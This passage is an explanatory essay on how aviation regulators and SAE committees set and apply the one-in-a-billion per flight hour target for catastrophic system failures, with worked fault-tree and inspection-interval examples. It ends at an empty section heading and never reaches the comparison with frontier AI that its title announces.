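# Aviation's numeric targets for catastrophic failure, the SAE methods behind them, and whether frontier AI could divide the work the same way

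## Who writes what in aircraft certification

A type certificate is a government authority's approval of an aircraft design. An airline cannot put a new model of large passenger aeroplane into service until the manufacturer holds one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them in the European Union. A manufacturer selling in both markets needs approval from both agencies. In practice, one agency certifies the design and the other then validates that certification.

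An aircraft manufacturer must show, among other things, that failures in systems such as flight controls, hydraulics, electrical power and software will hardly ever cause a disaster. For the worst class of failure, the accepted figure is about one in a billion per flight hour. That figure and the analysis that supports it come from four layers of text: a statute, a rule, the regulator's advisory material, and technical standards from two non-governmental bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. Public authorities set the target, which is the level of risk a system must not exceed, and engineers, most of them from industry, wrote the methods for showing that a design meets it. Whether frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, could come under a similar arrangement depends in part on how binding each of these layers is in aviation.

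### From application to certificate

The manufacturer, which the regulations call the "applicant", applies to the authority for certification. The two then agree on the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet, normally as they stood on the date of application. New rules therefore apply first to new designs, and many aeroplanes now in service hold certificates under older wording. When a design has a novel feature that the existing requirements do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for that design alone. For more than twenty years it used special conditions for flight control systems whose failure could change the loads on the structure, and it adopted a general rule only in 2024.

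The applicant next proposes how it will show compliance with each item on the list, runs the analyses and the ground, simulator and flight tests, and submits the results. The applicant bears the burden of proof throughout. The authority's engineers, or designees whom the FAA authorises to act for it, review the evidence and decide whether the design complies.

### Statute, rule and circular in the United States

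Congress wrote the statutes that sit above the FAA's regulations. Section 44701 of Title 49 of the United States Code charges the FAA with promoting safe flight by prescribing regulations and minimum standards for aircraft design, and section 44704 covers the certificates, but neither section specifies a failure probability.

Under that authority the FAA wrote 14 CFR 25.1309, part of the airworthiness standards for transport category aeroplanes. Its current text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule in force since 26 September 2024. Section 25.1309 is legally binding, so the FAA cannot certify a design that falls short of it unless the agency grants an exemption or finds that another feature gives an equivalent level of safety.

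The target is in paragraph (b) and applies to failure conditions, which are states caused by one or more failures or errors that affect the aircraft or people. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Each catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The rule does not include the figure of one in a billion. The FAA also defines "extremely improbable" in words, as a condition that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type.

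The rule does contain one probability. It applies to catastrophes that need only two failures, when one of them could remain latent, meaning undetected and unannounced, for more than one flight. The applicant must then show that further fault tolerance is impractical, that the catastrophe remains "remote" once the latent failure is present, and that the latent failures paired with each active failure have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. Since the FAA put that number into binding law, it seems to have left out the better-known target for catastrophic failures deliberately.

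The rule covers systems, not the strength of the wings or the way the aeroplane flies, so it applies to the stall warning system but not to the aeroplane's inherent stall behaviour. Paragraph (b) also excludes certain failures of emergency lighting and of equipment that helps people down from the exits, such as slides, because evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not define scenarios and assign them probabilities. The FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

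The numbers first appear in the third layer, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). This is Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, dated 30 August 2024, which replaced an edition of June 1988. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to comply. The FAA says this one does not have the "force and effect of law", that its use is voluntary, and that the agency will consider other methods. Even the word "must" in the circular binds only an applicant who has chosen to follow it. Following the circular does not guarantee approval either. If the FAA learns of circumstances in which a design that follows it would not meet the rule, the agency may ask for more evidence.

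The FAA sometimes moves material between the rule and the circular. Until 2024 the rule prescribed matters that the safety analysis had to cover, and the FAA then moved those mandatory methods to the circular. Its December 2022 proposal would also have put a 1-in-1,000 limit in the rule for a much wider set of latent failures. Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, objected that this could be burdensome regardless of how many other failures had to coincide before any harm followed. The FAA removed the wider limit from the rule and kept it in the circular as one possible means of compliance.

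Practice can also change before any official text does. The 1988 circular had no separate "hazardous" class. A working group of the FAA's rulemaking advisory committee recommended one in a 2002 draft circular, nicknamed "Arsenal", and applicants worked to that draft for about two decades before the FAA formally adopted the class.

### The European counterpart

In the European Union, the Parliament and the Council set binding essential safety requirements, in general terms, in Regulation (EU) 2018/1139. EASA adds the detail in certification specifications (CS-25 for large aeroplanes) and in Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC), its equivalent of the American circulars. CS 25.1309 is the counterpart of the American rule, and AMC 25.1309 contains the severity classes and their numeric targets.

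Unlike American regulations, EASA's certification specifications are non-binding technical standards, because EASA cannot legislate. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* describes them as "used for establishing the certification basis" for later applications. Once EASA has put CS 25.1309 into the certification basis of a particular aeroplane, the applicant has to meet it or persuade EASA to accept an equivalent. The difference from American regulations therefore has little practical effect on the manufacturer, but it matters more to EASA, which can amend a specification without going back to the legislature.

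Amendment 24, of January 2020, introduced the European wording on latent failures, and the 2024 American rule follows it closely. Manufacturers wanted the rules to match, and almost every organisation that commented on the FAA's proposal asked for closer alignment, because two sets of criteria would mean showing compliance twice for the same design. The remaining differences are mostly in wording. For example, EASA asks whether additional "redundancy" is impractical, but the FAA wrote "fault tolerance" because it thought some readers might take "redundancy" as an instruction to design the system in a particular way.

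### The scale and its unit

The circular pairs each severity class with an allowed probability, in words and then in numbers. The FAA harmonised the classes and values with those in EASA's AMC 25.1309.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed probability in words | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | No requirement |
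| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or higher workload; distress, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to be reliable, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
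| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

For minor failure conditions, the number is only a reference, and the FAA does not ask for a calculation. In practice, "on the order of" means that a calculated probability can exceed the target by a factor of two for remote conditions and a factor of three for extremely remote and extremely improbable ones. A calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ can therefore still pass as extremely improbable.

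The boundary between the last two rows involves a judgement about how many deaths make a failure catastrophic. Transport Canada argued that any fatality should count. The FAA declined, citing its own long-standing findings, industry practice and harmonisation with EASA. The catastrophic class covers "multiple" deaths, which means two or more in a safety assessment, but the hazardous class also allows for fatal injuries to "a relatively small number" of people, and the FAA chose not to define that number. So a failure condition that kills someone may be allowed a probability a hundred times higher than one that brings down the aeroplane.

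The unit needs some care. The average probability per flight hour of a failure condition is the number of times analysts predict it will occur over the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by the total hours that those aeroplanes will fly. In practice they work out the probability for one average flight and divide by its length. For a flight of two and a half hours:

(2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight) ÷ (2.5 hours per flight) = 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

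If a thousand aeroplanes of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 60 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of occurrences of a given catastrophic failure condition is 0.06, so it is reasonable not to anticipate one, as the verbal definition requires. With ten thousand aeroplanes the expected number rises to 0.6, and the verbal definition becomes stricter than the numeric target. The target applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aeroplane as a whole, because of how British regulators derived it in the Concorde era.

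Averaging can understate a concentrated risk, so the circular includes corrections. If a failure condition is tied to one phase of flight, the FAA expects the applicant to divide its per-flight probability by one hour, whatever the length of the flight. Suppose a failure matters only during landing and has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, on an aeroplane whose average flight lasts ten hours. Dividing by ten hours would give 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target, but dividing by one hour gives 5 × 10⁻⁹, which misses it. The chance that a hidden fault is already present grows with every flight since the last inspection, so for latent failures the applicant calculates the probability for each flight between inspections and takes the mean.

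### The standards and the committees behind them

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes two Aerospace Recommended Practices that explain how to do such an analysis more fully than the rule or the circular does. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and systems, including development assurance, the planned checks against design errors. ARP4761A covers safety assessment, with techniques such as fault trees. Aerospace America, a trade magazine, reports that the first is known as the "what to do book" and the second as the "how to do it" book. Both practices first appeared in late 1996, and the current editions date from December 2023. EUROCAE publishes the same texts in Europe as ED-79B and ED-135.

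SAE's committee S-18 writes the methods jointly with EUROCAE's working group WG-63. S-18 was formed in 1992 on the FAA's recommendation. According to SAE International's *Evolving SAE Aircraft Safety Standards* (2023), the FAA tasked it with capturing "consensus industry safety procedures" in a recommended practice. Its officers come from the companies that use the methods. The acting vice chair in March 2023 was Andy Wallington, a system safety engineer at Boeing, who said in *The twin pillars of aircraft safety* (2023) that SAE committees help to develop guidance "both for the practitioners and the regulators". WG-63's leadership includes an engineer from Safran, the French maker of engines and aircraft equipment. Regulators' staff also take part in SAE committees, but as contributors to an industry consensus. The FAA judges the methods separately, in its circulars.

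Company engineers help to draft the target as well as the methods. The FAA drew the 2024 rule largely from the recommendations of working groups under its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which manufacturers, airlines and other interested parties advise it. The group that proposed common criteria for latent failures worked from 2006 to 2010; EASA adopted its proposals in 2020 and the FAA in 2024. The target and the methods differ in who has the authority to adopt the text. The FAA has that authority over the rule, and it rejected some of the changes manufacturers wanted. Two trade associations and Gulfstream, for instance, wanted the definition of a hazardous failure condition to cover only the aeroplane's occupants, but the FAA kept the word "persons", which includes ground crew.

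### How far the texts lean on each other

In the circular, the FAA recognises the SAE methods, "when correctly applied, as valid for showing compliance" with paragraph (b), but adds that it does not mean to confine applicants to these documents. SAE International likewise presents its *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) as guidelines that an applicant may use, and states in the scope that "other processes may be equally effective".

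In practice, applicants have stronger reasons to use the SAE documents than this language suggests. The FAA refers them to ARP4761 for the details of calculating the average probability per flight hour, and calls ARP4754 the industry standard of practice for certifying highly integrated or complex systems. An applicant who wants to use another method has to devise it and convince the authority that it works. The FAA advises early agreement on the means of compliance whichever method is used, and few manufacturers would have much reason to develop their own when the standard already provides one.

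The two agencies also differ in whether they cite particular editions. In its circular, the FAA cites the SAE documents without a revision letter and asks readers to use the latest version. EASA's 2020 guidance on flight control systems cites ARP4754A of 2010, or its EUROCAE equivalent, and ARP4761 of 1996. The FAA's approach lets a committee's revision reach applicants without a new circular, but it gives the FAA less control over what it has endorsed.

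The probabilities came from the FAA, not SAE. The FAA first attached numbers to the probability terms in a circular of September 1982, ten years before SAE's S-18 committee existed. SAE International's *ARP4761 Guidelines and Methods for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (1996) describes itself as a means of showing compliance with the American and European versions of 25.1309, and its severity table repeats the regulators' scale, with the American and European terms side by side. Engineers who follow the method also produce numbers when they divide the allowance for a failure condition among the parts of a system, but those are budgets for one design and must add up to no more than the regulator's figure.

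## How the figure of one in a billion was set and what force it has

British regulators arrived at the figure by way of Concorde, the supersonic airliner of the 1960s, and they began with the accident record. According to the history that the FAA appends to its 2024 circular, they put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that hazards in the aeroplane's systems accounted for a tenth of those accidents. Severe accidents due to the systems of the new aeroplane should therefore, they reasoned, happen less than once in ten million flight hours:

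10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

In the Concorde standard, this limit applied to all catastrophic failure conditions together. The regulators set numbers for the less severe classes but not for individual catastrophic failure conditions, because they relied first on fail-safe design, which requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

A limit on the total was awkward to use. A manufacturer could not show that it had met the limit until it had analysed every system numerically and added up the results, and the British regulators came to see that as onerous and somewhat impractical. In the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the general code into which they copied the Concorde requirements, they assumed that an aeroplane had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems and gave each an equal share:

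10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

An engineer working on hydraulics could now compare one result with one limit, without waiting for colleagues working on electrical power or flight controls. In exchange, regulators gave up checking the total for the whole aircraft.

### Evidence and assumption in the derivation

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the association of European regulators that preceded EASA, set out the same derivation in AMJ 25.1309, an advisory text on system design and analysis. They based the accident rate on "historical evidence" and presented the attribution of about 10 per cent of accidents to aircraft systems as part of the same record, but wrote that they had "arbitrarily" assumed about a hundred failure conditions.

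Even the two empirical inputs are coarse. Neither the JAA nor the FAA identifies the accidents, years or aeroplane types behind the rate of one per million hours, and both inputs are powers of ten. The JAA's rate also covers only accidents from "operational and airframe-related causes", which suggests that the calculation excluded deliberate acts from the start.

The derivation also contains a policy decision. The JAA thought it reasonable that systems in new designs should cause serious accidents no more often than systems in existing aeroplanes did. An authority that wanted new aeroplanes to be ten times safer in this respect could have used the same evidence to set a target of 10⁻¹⁰. When the FAA began to use numbers, it similarly wanted to ensure that the growing number of safety-critical systems would not raise the probability of a catastrophic accident.

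Dividing the allowance equally was a convenience. A failure that designers can easily make very rare gets the same allowance as one that is hard to control. The number of conditions also depends partly on how analysts write the list. They could treat the loss of all pitch control as one catastrophic failure condition, or list it separately for take-off, cruise and landing. Each entry has its own allowance of 10⁻⁹, so a longer list permits a higher total allowance for the same aeroplane.

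### The derivation with other inputs

The British calculation reduces to one formula:

limit per failure condition = (serious accidents per flight hour × share due to systems) ÷ number of catastrophic failure conditions

The first row of the table uses the British inputs. The other rows are illustrative arithmetic, not regulators' figures. The accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is a round number, not a measured current rate, and reflects the improvement in airline safety since the 1960s. The thousand failure conditions represent an aeroplane with many more interacting systems than Concorde had.

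| Serious accidents per flight hour | Share due to systems | Catastrophic failure conditions | Resulting limit for each, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 100 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10% | 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10% | 1,000 | 10⁻¹¹ |

A regulator who repeated the British reasoning today might therefore arrive at a limit ten or a hundred times lower. The share due to systems matters less, because doubling it to 20 per cent would raise the limit in the first row only to 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is within the factor of three that the FAA tolerates in a calculated result.

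If the limit stays at 10⁻⁹ and the aeroplane has a thousand catastrophic failure conditions, the formula allows its systems to cause catastrophes at a combined rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. That equals the rate the British regulators started from, which covered severe accidents from every cause. A fixed limit for each condition therefore achieves the FAA's aim of adding systems without adding risk only if the number of conditions stays near a hundred, or if most of them are much less probable than the limit allows.

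The FAA gives a different reason for keeping the old values. In its view, service experience has shown that fail-safe design, combined with qualitative and numerical guidance, continues to give acceptable safety. This supports the whole approach, but it doesn't show that 10⁻⁹ is the right number, because a good service record can't separate the effect of the number from the effects of redundancy, inspection and experienced reviewers.

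By 1988 the FAA had concluded that data on component failure rates were not precise enough to estimate the probabilities of failure conditions accurately. A much lower limit, such as 10⁻¹¹, would make results depend even more heavily on assumptions that nobody can test directly, like the independence of two failures.

### The limit over the life of a fleet

Suppose that the aeroplanes of one type fly 100 million hours in total, as 2,000 aeroplanes would if each flew 50,000 hours. (This arithmetic, too, is illustrative.) For one catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit, the expected number of occurrences over the life of the fleet is:

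10⁸ hours × 10⁻⁹ per hour = 0.1

If occurrences are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of at least one is about 9.5 per cent. This fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable" as something that nobody anticipates. For a hundred such conditions the expected number is:

100 × 0.1 = 10

The chance that the type completes its service without any of them is then about 1 in 22,000.

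This aeroplane would still comply, because the verbal definition, like the number, applies to each failure condition separately. Its designers could truthfully say that they did not expect any particular condition to occur, and still expect ten catastrophes from the whole list. The original limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together also allows ten catastrophes in 10⁸ hours, so the British regulators accepted this result when they chose that limit. If the probability of every condition were higher by the full factor of three allowed, the expected number would be thirty.

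A hundred conditions exactly at the limit is a worst case, since conditions with probabilities far below the limit add almost nothing to the total. But the FAA asks only for evidence on each condition, not for the total.

The FAA's stated objective has been for the term to describe a condition so improbable that nobody anticipates it on any transport category aeroplane to which the standard applies. Because the agency certifies one type at a time, however, it asks the applicant to consider only the aeroplanes covered by that application. A kind of failure can therefore meet the definition on every type and still not meet the broader objective. If twenty types each flew 10⁸ hours and each had the same kind of failure at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be two.

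### From the 1970 rule to the 2024 circular

Until 1970 the FAA evaluated systems against a "single fault" criterion. That year it revised the American rule to require applicants to consider multiple faults as well, and it introduced probability terms. It attached numbers to those terms twelve years later.

The term "extremely remote" appeared in American airworthiness rules as early as 1945. Sections 25.933 and 25.937 still use it in its original sense, which the FAA equates with today's "extremely improbable". On the current scale the two terms differ by a factor of a hundred, so a reader who applied the current definition of "extremely remote" to those sections would accept a much higher risk than the FAA intends.

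The numbers entered American guidance with the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), which mostly followed the British values. It defined three classes, "probable", "improbable" and "extremely improbable", with boundaries at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The FAA called the ranges "goals" and treated them as overlapping, because probability estimates are inexact. It wanted a common reference point so that people would differ less in how they read the words. Extremely improbable events were so unlikely that people could treat them as never occurring, "unless engineering judgment would require their consideration".

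The agency also offered a rule of thumb that needed no arithmetic, which was that the simultaneous failure of two reliable, independent systems, each with dual redundancy, would be expected to be extremely improbable in general. It allowed that an applicant with a very simple installation might succeed without the detailed formal procedures.

In its 1988 circular, the FAA kept 10⁻⁹ but replaced the earlier verbal definition with one based on the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. It explained that "on the order of" allowed for imprecise failure-rate data, and for the same reason it drew a wide line on its graph between acceptable and unacceptable risk. It attributed the numerical criteria to historical data on accidents and hazardous incidents but did not set out the British calculation.

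The JAA modelled their text on the 1988 circular and underlined the passages where they departed from it. The departures included keeping the British "hazardous" class and adding the derivation of the number, with its arbitrary count of a hundred failure conditions, so that European applicants could find it in official guidance. When the FAA added its own history of the figure in 2024, it described the hundred conditions as "theoretical". All of these texts give the same number for catastrophic failure conditions.

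### Words in the rule, number in the circular

For the 2024 revision, the FAA moved the definitions of its severity classes and probability terms into binding law, in a new section 25.4. Bombardier and Garmin had asked it to keep them in guidance, where it could change them more easily. The FAA replied that it had to define key terms that were new to the regulations. It did not explain in that reply why it moved only the verbal definitions and left the figures in the circular.

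The circular suggests some likely reasons why the number is not in the rule. The FAA generally considers a numerical analysis alone insufficient to show that a failure condition is extremely improbable, because the analytical process is variable and uncertain. If 10⁻⁹ were in the rule, an applicant who calculated that figure could argue that it had met the law, even if the FAA's engineers doubted the assumptions. The verbal definition also covers cases where a calculation would be of little use. In rare instances, for example, the FAA may agree that a theoretical failure is physically too implausible ever to happen.

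The FAA is willing to put some numbers in law. Section 25.1309 sets a 1-in-1,000 limit on certain latent failures, and section 25.671, on flight controls, sets a similar one. When an applicant evaluates a jammed control, the further failures that could then stop the aeroplane from flying on and landing safely may have a combined probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The FAA may treat this figure differently from one in a billion because component data and inspection intervals can support it far more directly.

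Applicants cannot ignore the figure of one in a billion merely because it is outside the rule. The FAA exempted flight control jams from paragraph (b) of section 25.1309, explaining that the paragraph "requires the applicant to determine numerical probabilities", which is impractical for jams. In the economic analysis of the same rule, it cited the 1988 circular's figure of 10⁻⁹ and said the new rule retained the traditional "average risk" requirement. The FAA thus describes the figure as voluntary guidance in one document and treats calculation as part of the legal requirement in another. Applicants with complex systems probably experience the calculation as a requirement.

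### What a calculated 10⁻⁹ is worth

An applicant who meets the number has, in the FAA's words, "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. The FAA gives the example of a failure condition that relevant experience indicates can occur. Suppose an analysis gives a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which meets the target, but the failure has already happened twice on aeroplanes with a closely similar system. Those failures are good reason to think the calculation is wrong, and the FAA would not accept the number alone as showing that the design meets the intent of the rule.

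An applicant can miss the one-in-a-billion figure and still comply. The FAA usually allows a factor of three, and may accept a larger one case by case because many features of the analysis can influence results at such low probabilities. In 1988 the FAA also allowed that experienced judgement could sometimes be enough for a catastrophic failure condition. The applicant needed service data showing no potentially catastrophic defects in identical or very similar systems that were commonly used.

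The FAA therefore considers more than the calculation. It asks applicants to justify their assumptions, data sources and analytical techniques. The evidence as a whole should convincingly show that the condition will not occur in service, provided that the manufacturer builds the aeroplane to the approved design and airlines operate and maintain it according to approved procedures.

The FAA also says that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations", although it called them goals in the 1982 circular and their derivation started from an accident rate. The statements are compatible if the number is a goal for the calculated probability of one failure condition and not a forecast of how often aeroplanes will crash. The FAA applies it only to hazards that are "statistically controllable", which in practice means failures whose rates engineers can estimate and reduce.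 An accident-rate goal would also have to cover the nine-tenths of severe accidents that the British regulators attributed to other causes.

### Hazards outside the number

The figure of one in a billion does not cover sabotage. Safety assessments account for external events such as lightning, icing and bird strikes, but the FAA's definition of these events excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". The JAA had also excluded sabotage from its definition of an event.

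During the 2024 rulemaking, Boeing asked for a clearer statement that safety assessments need not consider collisions, "intentional or not". The FAA kept its definition of external events unchanged. It replied that the definition already excludes intentional collisions because they are intentional acts. An unintentional collision may result from the failure of equipment on board, which is not an external event because it originates in the aeroplane. The system safety assessment therefore still covers equipment failures that lead to a collision, but not collisions that a pilot or intruder causes deliberately.

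Separating accidental failures from deliberate attacks makes good technical sense. Engineers reach figures such as 10⁻⁹ largely by multiplying the probabilities of independent failures. An attacker can disable two independent channels on the same flight, so their separate failure rates can't be used to estimate that risk. An aeroplane could meet 10⁻⁹ for every catastrophic failure condition and still be easy to attack, so its protection against attack depends on other requirements. The FAA's circular lists separate industry documents on airworthiness security, published by the American standards body RTCA.

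The safety assessment covers human error but mostly leaves it out of the probability calculation, because the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by flight crews or maintenance workers. Instead, the applicant checks that the crew will recognise a failure indication and can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. If the indication is recognisable and the response does not involve excessive workload, the applicant may assume that the crew succeeds. A calculated probability can therefore depend on a human action that is assumed never to fail. If the crew cannot do what is necessary, the applicant must change the task or the system.

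Software errors have no usable failure rate either, and the FAA and the JAA address them by controlling the development process. Paragraph (b) also excludes some physical failures that can destroy an aeroplane, including the release of propeller debris and the uncontained failure of an engine rotor, in which fragments escape the engine casing. Other sections of the regulations cover these failures. The rule does not apply to an aeroplane in storage or undergoing shop maintenance.

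### How far industry shaped the target

British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure, and the FAA adopted it in 1982, ten years before it assigned the first of the working-group tasks that led to the 2024 rule. The FAA's history does not cover manufacturers' part in the British work, so their influence at that stage is unknown. No later advisory group changed the figure for catastrophic failure conditions.

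Industry has had much more influence on the text around the number, because the FAA relied on its advisory working groups for the guidance as well as for the rule. The wording of the guidance affects which failures must meet 10⁻⁹ and what evidence is enough to show that they do.

The boundary between hazardous and catastrophic failures is an example. The FAA had proposed a note defining a "small number" of fatal injuries as one in safety assessments. A failure expected to kill one person could then have been classed as hazardous, while a failure expected to kill two would have been catastrophic. Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier, Garmin and two trade associations objected that the note was too restrictive. The FAA removed it, saying that applicants had long judged this question differently depending on aeroplane size, number of occupants and fleet size, and that it would continue to accept the practice.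 Manufacturers therefore kept some discretion over which of the two limits applies to a failure.

Working groups have also extended the use of probability to new areas. Under the previous rule on thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow the aeroplane after landing, an applicant had to show that the aeroplane would remain controllable if a reverser deployed in flight. A working group on engine installations recommended letting the applicant show instead that unwanted deployment was extremely improbable. The FAA approved many designs on this basis as equivalent in safety, and then wrote the option into the 2024 rule.

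One commenter, Air Tech Consulting, wanted to keep the old requirement and cited three in-flight reverser deployments in the previous twelve months. The FAA answered that all three were component failures or false indications, with no actual reversal of thrust. It acknowledged a real in-flight deployment on a FedEx MD-11 in June 2023, after the comment period had closed, but noted that the manufacturer had not used the reliability approach to certify that aeroplane's reversers. The change made the probability target more important, because an applicant may now rely on a calculation that the event is sufficiently improbable, where it once had to show that the aeroplane could survive it.

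Boeing, Gulfstream and two trade associations wanted the rule to make the acceptability of a latent failure depend on the probability and severity of its outcome. The FAA refused to change the rule but included this approach in the circular as a means of compliance for catastrophic failure conditions. It did not do the same for hazardous failure conditions because the working group had not considered them.

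The FAA also refused requests that it thought would reduce safety. In the new rule on how systems affect the aeroplane's structure, Bombardier and Airbus wanted to leave out single failures if the applicant could show them to be extremely improbable. Transport Canada, itself a regulator, supported the change. The FAA insisted that applicants assume single failures regardless of their probability.

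Regulators alone therefore set the figure of 10⁻⁹ and had the legal authority to adopt it. But manufacturers helped to draft many of the definitions and exceptions that determine how the figure applies, or persuaded the FAA to change them. Regulators still had to coordinate that work. Several working groups responsible for different parts of the aeroplane had produced inconsistent criteria for latent failures, so the FAA and the European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities decided that they needed a single standard, which the working group of 2006 to 2010 drafted.

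## How SAE ARP4761 tests a design against the target

A manufacturer cannot show by flying that a failure condition meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because at that rate the failure would be expected only about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers instead take the failure rates of individual parts, which are high enough to measure, and calculate how likely the parts are to fail in a combination that causes the condition. The result also depends on how long a failure can go unnoticed and, above all, on whether the failures are independent.

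ARP4761 explains how to test a design against the target. The current edition, SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), has 692 pages, up from 331 in SAE International's *Guidelines and Methods for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (1996). The FAA outlines the process much more briefly in an appendix to its circular and draws it as a V, with the assessment of the proposed design on the left and of the final design on the right.

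An imaginary aeroplane has two channels for moving its elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. Channel A moves them in normal flight and fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. Channel B is a standby that takes over when A fails. B fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and nobody notices when it does, because B has nothing to do while A is working. If both channels fail, the pilots lose control of pitch. An average flight lasts two and a half hours. Real flight control systems are more complicated, but the method is the same.

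### From functions to requirements

The process begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aeroplane and each of its systems must do, and consider what would happen in each phase of flight if a function stopped or worked wrongly. They draw on service experience with similar aeroplanes, and at the level of the whole aeroplane they ignore how the design provides the function. For pitch control, the failures they consider would include the loss of all control, an elevator movement that nobody commanded, and the loss of A while B still works.

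The output is a list of failure conditions, each with a severity class that sets its allowed probability. Losing all pitch control would usually destroy the aeroplane, so it is catastrophic and its limit is 10⁻⁹. Losing A alone might be minor or major, depending on how much extra work it gives the crew. The severity classes also determine how strictly the manufacturer must guard against design errors, which ARP4754 covers.

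Classifying failures takes judgement, and the FAA calls this step "necessarily qualitative". It expects the applicant to involve its specialists in systems, structures, propulsion and flight test, and to consult the authority early. If the effects are complex, the applicant may need tests or simulations to confirm the class. Identifying every failure condition matters as much as classifying them, because one that nobody thinks of gets no limit and no analysis. Combinations are probably the hardest to find. Several failure conditions that are individually minor or major can be catastrophic if one fault causes them all on the same flight.

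The next step is the preliminary system safety assessment. Engineers take the failure conditions and a proposed architecture, and ask whether the architecture could meet the limits. Channel A alone could not, because its failure rate is ten thousand times too high. Nor would a much better single channel do, since the rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe. The designers therefore add B, and can now calculate how reliable B has to be:

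10⁻⁹ per hour ÷ 10⁻⁵ per hour = 10⁻⁴

When A fails, the chance that B has already failed must be no more than 1 in 10,000. Because B fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, that chance reaches the limit after 100 hours without a check. The preliminary assessment therefore sets a maximum failure rate for each channel, a check of B every 100 hours, and a requirement that the two channels fail independently. The applicant's own engineers judge whether these requirements are achievable. The FAA considers it essential to settle the means of compliance this early, because a workable safety assessment may prove impossible for some architectures.

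### The fault tree and the check interval

A fault tree starts from the failure condition and works down to the events that could cause it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The tree for the elevators has one AND gate, with the failures of A and B below it. PTC's *Figure D8*, from the manual of a commercial analysis program, reproduces an ARP4761 example with the same structure. In that example, two failures together cause the loss of a function, and one of them can be latent.

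The inputs are the design and, for each event, a failure rate and an exposure time, which is the period during which the failure could have happened without anyone fixing it. PTC's *SAE Fault Tree Calculations* explains that an item known to work at the start of a flight and operating throughout has an exposure time of one average flight. That applies to A, while B's exposure time is the interval between checks.

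The fault tree yields a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that would cause the failure condition, with a probability for each. The elevators have only one, A and B together. A real tree can have dozens, which makes an exact calculation impractical. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* notes that for 30 cut sets the full formula has over a billion terms. Analysts often add up the probabilities instead, which can overstate the total but not understate it.

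With a check every 100 hours, the calculation for the end of the interval is:

10⁻⁶ per hour × 100 hours = 10⁻⁴

10⁻⁵ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

With a check every 1,000 hours, the probability that B has failed rises to 10⁻³ and the result to 10⁻⁸ per hour. These figures describe the last flight before the check. The probability that B has failed is near zero just after a check and grows steadily until the next one, so its average is about half the final value. The limit applies to the average probability per flight hour, which is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the shorter interval and 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the longer one.

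MathPages derives the factor of a half by adding up the probabilities flight by flight. For N flights between checks, the exact factor is (N + 1) ÷ 2N, which is 51 per cent for the forty flights in 100 hours. If both failures can stay hidden over the same interval, the factor is about a third, because both probabilities are highest at the same time. An analyst who multiplied the two averages would get a quarter and understate the risk.

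| Interval between checks of B | Probability that B has failed by the end | Both channels, end of interval, per hour | Both channels, average, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 200 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 600 hours | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 hours | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

An engineer who used the end-of-interval figure would ask for a check every 100 hours. Using the average would allow 200 hours between checks, and the factor of three that the FAA may tolerate would extend this to 600. The same hardware could therefore need up to six times as many inspections, depending on how the engineer reads the calculation. The FAA's short illustration uses the end-of-interval product and pairs a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ with a latent probability of 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to the 100-hour check.

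### A faulty formula in the circular

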